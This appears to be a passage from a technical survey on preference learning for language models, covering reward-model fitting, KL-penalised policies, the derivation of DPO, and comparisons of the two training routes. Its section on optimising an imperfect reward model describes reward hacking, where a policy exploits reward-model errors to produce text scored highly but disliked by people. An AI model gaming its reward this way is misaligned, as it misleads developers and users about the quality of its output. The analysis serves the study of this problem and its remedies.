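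A pipeline that keeps only the fitted scores treats a gap between two scores the same way whether it was estimated from ten comparisons or ten thousand. Reporting error bars would help, but Liu and colleagues consider valid error bars for reward models largely an open problem when annotators differ and earlier answers influence which pairs they compare next.

### How separate reward fitting can trap a learner

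Discarding uncertainty can do lasting harm when a learner collects its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues demonstrate this with a task of two steps, in which the agent chooses action A or B at each step and observes only the total reward. The choice at the first step makes no difference. The learner considers two possible reward functions:

| | First step | A at the second step | B at the second step | Total ending in A | Total ending in B |
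|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False reward | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The agent should end with A. But both functions predict a total of 0.39 for every episode that ends with B, so the false one fits perfectly until the agent tries A. Suppose that the learner breaks this tie in favour of the false reward. It then explores optimistically, treating the fitted rewards as correct. It keeps every value function that is roughly consistent with those rewards on past episodes, and follows the one that predicts the highest total. There are four candidates:

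| Predicted total | Preferred action at the second step | Squared inconsistency per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | B | 0.04 |
| 0.40 (correct for the true reward) | A | 0.08 |
| 0.39 (correct for the false reward) | B | 0 |
| 0.20 | A | 0.04 |

The correct value function has the largest inconsistency. It implies rewards of 0.20 at the first step and 0.19 for B, while the fitted rewards are 0 and 0.39, so it is off by 0.20 on each. Whenever the learner still keeps a function that ranks A above B, it also keeps the one that predicts 0.59 and ranks B above A. The agent therefore ends every episode with B and loses 0.01 each time, however long it runs.

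The joint algorithm of Chen, Jia and colleagues chooses a reward function and a value function together. After enough episodes ending in B, only two pairs are fully consistent: the true reward with a predicted total of 0.40, and the false reward with 0.39. An optimistic learner picks the pair with the higher prediction and tries A. The observed total of 0.40 rules out the false reward, which predicted 0.38 for A. If the false reward had been correct, the trial would have returned 0.38 and the learner would have gone back to B.

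The counterexample works only if the tie is broken the wrong way in every round and the learner runs only its own optimistic policy, since a single random episode ending in A would reveal the false reward. The proof concerns numerical totals, but a similar problem exists for comparisons. If both trajectories come from a policy that always ends with B, the judge chooses between equals and the answers contain no information about A.

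### What the penalty for leaving the starting policy replaces

With the pipeline's usual penalty for leaving the starting policy π₀, the objective for each prompt is

average of s(y) under π − β · KL(π, π₀),

where y is a response and β, in this section, is the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses from the new policy π. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing to a single high-reward answer.

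The best policy for this objective has an explicit formula:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(s(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies it to four responses.

| Response | Score | Starting probability | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10% | 34% | 66% | over 99.9% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 38% | 27% | 0.01% |
| C | 0 | 60% | 28% | 7% | almost 0 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

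If scores lie between 0 and 1, the formula changes the probability of any response by a factor of at most e^(1/β) in either direction. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to do without optimism and pessimism in one-step problems. In each round, the learner compares a response from its current policy with one from the starting policy, π₀. It then refits the preference model by maximum likelihood and computes the best penalised policy for the fitted model, with no exploration bonus. Because every candidate policy stays within this factor of π₀, the learner keeps trying every response that might matter. A learner with this penalty would also escape the trap above, provided the starting policy sometimes chose A.

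The regret grows as log T, compared with √T in earlier sections, but it measures a different loss, the shortfall in the penalised objective. This shortfall equals β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learned policy and the best penalised one. For small errors in the scores, the divergence is proportional to the square of the error. The squared error after t rounds is about 1/t, so the total over T rounds grows as log T. Without the penalty, a small error can switch the learner to a different response altogether, so the loss need not shrink with the square of the error.

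For general preferences, where a probability of winning replaces the score, Wu and colleagues' bound also contains the factor e^(1/β). At β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the factor is about 22,000 for quantities between 0 and 1. The penalty ensures that the learner eventually tries every relevant response, but this may take a long time if the penalty is weak.

Good coverage also remains necessary. For numerical ratings, *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proves a bound on the number of samples proportional to the larger of D²/β² and 1/(βε), where D measures how poorly the starting policy covers the possible responses. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the coverage term D²/β² is larger when D exceeds about 3.2.

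With recorded data, the Kullback–Leibler penalty doesn't separate well-supported estimates from lucky ones because, unlike a pessimistic penalty, it doesn't depend on how many comparisons each route has. In the earlier example with two floor routes, the clear route had an estimated score of 1.99 after 200 comparisons, and the chair route had 2.20 after only ten. If the starting policy takes each route equally often, the penalised policy takes the chair route 55% of the time at β = 1 and 89% at β = 0.1, although the clear route is better.

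Response D in the table has the highest score, but the formula never selects it because the starting policy never produces it. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, points out that penalised training only reweights responses that the starting policy already supports. Even among those responses, the target policy balances a high score against staying close to the starting policy. At β = 1, the policy in the table has an average score of about 1.1, while always answering A would score 2.

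Kang therefore separates two tasks, recovering the whole penalised policy and identifying the best supported response. The second can be much easier. If the best response leads by a fixed margin, the learner picks the wrong one only when its estimates are far off, and the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Reaching an expected loss of ε then takes about log(1/ε) comparisons instead of 1/ε, and an online learner's total loss stays bounded however long it runs.

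These guarantees apply to the response with the highest learned score, not to a typical response from the trained policy. For a language model, finding that response exactly would require searching an enormous set of texts. The proof also requires every candidate reward function, not just the true one, to have a unique best response that outscores all others by at least a fixed margin, which is the same for every function. Near-ties between good answers violate this condition.

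### Deriving direct preference optimization

The formula for the best penalised policy also makes it possible to skip the reward model. This is the idea behind direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues derive in three steps:

1. Solve the formula for the score. Taking logarithms gives s(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.
2. Insert this into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels. The probability that the judge prefers y₁ to y₂ becomes σ(β log(π\*(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − β log(π\*(y₂)/π₀(y₂))).
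3. Replace π\* by a trainable policy π and maximise the likelihood of the recorded choices.

DPO therefore still fits a latent score. The score has the form β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), and the policy that maximises the penalised objective for this score is π itself, so DPO needs no second stage of training. In the table at β = 1, the log-ratios for A, B and C are 1.23, 0.23 and −0.77. Each is 1 lower than the one before, as in the original scores.

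As in ordinary logistic regression, each comparison affects the fit in proportion to the probability that the current policy assigns to the opposite preference. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the log-probability of preferred responses and lowered that of rejected ones without this weighting, the model produced meaningless text on summarisation prompts, such as the word "when" repeated many times.

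They prove that the log-ratio form can represent every possible set of score differences if β is positive and the starting policy gives every response a positive probability. For DPO to find the same policy as the pipeline, several further conditions must hold:

- The Bradley–Terry model must be correct. (A version for rankings uses the Plackett–Luce model.)
- The policy class must contain the best penalised policy. A neural network that is too small or partly frozen may not be able to represent it.
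- The comparisons must cover the relevant responses and be numerous enough to determine the score gaps.
- The policy must be able to set the probability of each outcome separately, so chance events in the environment can break the derivation.

The robot with the cup violates the last condition. A policy that crosses the rug more often makes dry crossings and spills more common by the same factor. If the robot's later moves don't depend on the spill, both trajectories have the same log-ratio and DPO gives them the same score, but the judge prefers the dry crossing 98% of the time. Text generation avoids this problem because choosing a token (a word or part of a word) completely determines the next state.

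With limited data, DPO can also move the policy far from π₀ even when β is large. Suppose π₀ gives two responses 50% each, their true scores differ by 4, and the judge prefers the better one in all 20 recorded comparisons. At β = 10, the correct penalised policy gives the better response 60% of the time. But DPO's likelihood keeps rising as the probability of the other response falls towards zero, whatever the value of β. A reward model with the small weight penalty from the earlier estimation example would estimate the gap as 3.9, and the resulting policy would also give the better response about 60% of the time. DPO needs early stopping or another restriction to keep the policy close to π₀.

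DPO's likelihood depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. If both start at 10%, training can improve the fit by reducing the preferred response to 5% and the rejected one to 0.5%. The freed 14.5 percentage points go to other responses, which judges may never have compared with either of these.

Some direct methods drop the Bradley–Terry assumption. Liu and colleagues describe a family of objectives that maximise an increasing function of a response's win rate against the starting policy's responses, minus the usual penalty. If the function is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the objective gives the same policy as DPO. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a rise in the win rate from 99% to 99.99% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 99%. Using the win rate itself avoids this, but the objective then no longer measures the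 latent score.

### When each route does better

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two routes for one-step problems with finitely many prompts and responses. The score is linear in d_R features, and the log-probabilities of the policy are linear in d_P features, apart from normalisation. They measure the shortfall in true score, without the Kullback–Leibler penalty, and assume that each method solves its optimisation problem exactly. Leaving out coverage and other constants, the shortfall due to estimation error from n comparisons is of order

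- √(d_R/n) for a reward model followed by policy training
- d_P/(βn) for DPO

The reward-model term is also multiplied by κ. Both methods lose some further performance because they target a penalised policy instead of the best one.

If both dimensions are 10 and β = 0.1, DPO has the smaller estimation term once there are more than 1,000 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the terms are 0.32 for the reward model and 1 for DPO, and with 10,000 they are 0.032 and 0.010. DPO's advantage at large n applies only to reaching the penalised target. If β stays fixed, the error due to the penalty doesn't shrink with more data. A pipeline with a reward model can remove this error by setting β to zero, but doing so in DPO would make the estimation term infinite. The best compromise for DPO is to reduce β in proportion to √(d_P/n), so that its estimation term also scales as √(d_P/n).

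The comparison then depends mainly on the number of features. For DPO, Nika and colleagues assume that the policy features can express every score the reward features can. Unless some reward features are redundant, d_P is then at least as large as d_R, so under these conditions DPO cannot get a better bound from having fewer features. They extend the analysis to multi-step tasks with deterministic transitions, where the gap may be wider because a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

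The comparison changes if the true score is not linear in the reward features. If the best linear approximation is wrong by up to ε_app, the bound for the reward-model route includes an extra 2ε_app that more data cannot remove. DPO's extra term is at most the same size and can be reduced by lowering β as data accumulate, provided the policy class still contains the best penalised policy.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, remove the restriction to linear models and measure performance on the penalised objective. They first suppose that comparisons are unlimited, so that the only errors come from model classes that are too small:

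| | The reward class contains the true score | The reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| The policy class contains the best policy | Both routes find it | DPO does at least as well |
| The policy class does not | The reward-model route does at least as well | Either can do better; they tie if the two classes are equivalent |

With a correct reward model, policy training can search for the highest-scoring policy in a restricted class. DPO instead finds the policy in that class whose log-ratios best predict the recorded choices, and this policy may score lower. Shi and colleagues construct a case with a restricted policy class in which online DPO, which collects new comparisons during training, does no better than offline DPO, even with a specially designed sampling rule. When the reward and policy classes are both wrong in the same way, however, online DPO can outperform both the reward-model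 pipeline and offline DPO, because its new comparisons cover responses that the current policy produces.

Even when both classes are large enough, DPO can have a harder function to learn. A reward model scores the finished text, but a policy assigns a probability to each token before the rest is written, so its probability for the first token must reflect how the response is likely to continue. Suppose a first token leads to continuations with scores of 0 and 2, equally likely under π₀. At β = 1, the token's value is log((e⁰ + e²)/2), or 1.43. If π₀ produced the better continuation only 10% of the time, the value would be 0.49. DPO has to learn a different token value in each case, even though the scores of the finished responses are the same.

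A score that depends on few features may require a policy that depends on many. Shi and colleagues prove this for two-token responses where only k of d features matter for the first token. A reward model can estimate the score gaps with mean squared error of order k log d/n, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n once n is of order d² or more, up to logarithms. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, the ratio of d/n to k log d/n is about 14.

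This advantage requires a reward estimator that limits the number of features it uses, and such an estimator is generally hard to compute. For a practical alternative, the theorem gives only √(k log d/n). With a million comparisons, this is 0.008, worse than the 0.001 for DPO. The theorem therefore proves no advantage for the practical estimator in the range where DPO's lower bound applies.

Experiments with GPT-2-large, a language model with 774 million parameters, followed the predicted pattern. The researchers took prompts and comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, used another model as the true reward, and ran each experiment three times.

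- When they froze the first half of the policy network and used the true reward, the reward-model route did better than online DPO.
- When they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model, online DPO did better.
- When they restricted both, online DPO again did better, probably because the reward model was the more restricted of the two.
- With between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model recovered preferences better than DPO's log-ratios, especially with little data.

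These are small models by current standards, and no people judged the results. But the findings help explain why earlier results conflict. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO outperformed the pipeline at producing positive film reviews and matched or exceeded it in summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues attribute the film-review result partly to a weak reward model, and cite larger studies in which the pipeline did better with a good reward model.

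### Optimising an imperfect reward model

Accuracy on held-out choices measures errors on the kinds of responses already in the data. Policy training makes high-scoring responses more common, including those that score highly only because the reward model is wrong. This is called reward hacking. Liu and colleagues report that it can produce repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated text that the reward model rates highly but people do not.

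A reward model can have high held-out accuracy and still give bad responses high scores. Suppose one in 1,000 responses from the starting policy contains a trick, and the reward model gives these responses a score of 10 although people consider them the worst. All other responses score 0. About 0.2% of random pairs include the trick, so it lowers held-out accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The table shows how often the trick appears after optimisation. In best-of-N sampling, the model generates N responses and returns the one with the highest learned score, without further training.

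| Method | Share of responses with the trick |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.1% |
| Policy training, β = 5 | 0.7% |
| Policy training, β = 2 | 13% |
| Policy training, β = 1 | 96% |
| Best of 16 | 1.6% |
| Best of 100 | 9.5% |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% |

A stronger penalty limits the damage but also limits real improvement, because the penalty depends only on how common a response was, not on whether the reward model scores it accurately.

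Measuring the harm from exploiting reward errors requires a reward that the learner cannot see. Shi and colleagues had such a reward in their experiments. Their pipeline outperformed a restricted online DPO policy when it trained with the true reward, but fell behind an unrestricted one when it used a poorly fitted reward model. Both the policy and the reward model changed between these experiments, so the results do not show how much of the loss came from exploiting errors. For best-of-N sampling, Rafailov and colleagues found that performance in summarisation and dialogue stopped improving after roughly 64 to 128 samples. Reward errors could contribute to this plateau, but so could a lack of better responses to find.

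One remedy is to bring uncertainty back into the pipeline. Liu and colleagues describe methods that average several reward models or subtract a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from the score, much as pessimistic offline methods do. If only one of five models wrongly rewards the trick, the trick's average score drops from 10 to 2, and at β = 1 it appears in 0.7% of responses instead of 96%. Averaging does not help if all five models make the same mistake, which is likely when they are trained on the same biased comparisons.

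DPO does not train a separate reward model, but its log-ratios are also estimated scores, and they can be wrong for responses that the comparisons do not cover.

### Beside automatically checked rewards

For some tasks, developers can replace the learned reward with a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with a known solution or running code against tests. Liu and colleagues call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards in their April 2026 survey, and give the language models DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1 as examples. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

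A checker removes much of the statistical problem that preference-based methods address, because there is no link function to assume, no disagreement between annotators and no factor of κ. The learner still has to find correct answers. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a batch of 16 contains no success 85% of the time, and 16 equal rewards don't show which attempt was closest. A judge who compares failed attempts could provide that information, if their preferences reflect partial progress. When every step must be correct, Ren and Xie's exponential lower bound for recorded outcomes can also apply to checked answers.

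Checkers also measure only part of what people want. Tests can show that a program returns the right output on the tested cases, but not that the accompanying explanation is helpful or its tone suitable. Liu and colleagues therefore regard verifiable rewards as a complement to human feedback, with automatic checks used where correctness can be tested and learned preferences used for subjective or context-dependent qualities. When a language model replaces the human judges, the model's biases carry over into the policy, so many systems keep some human labels.
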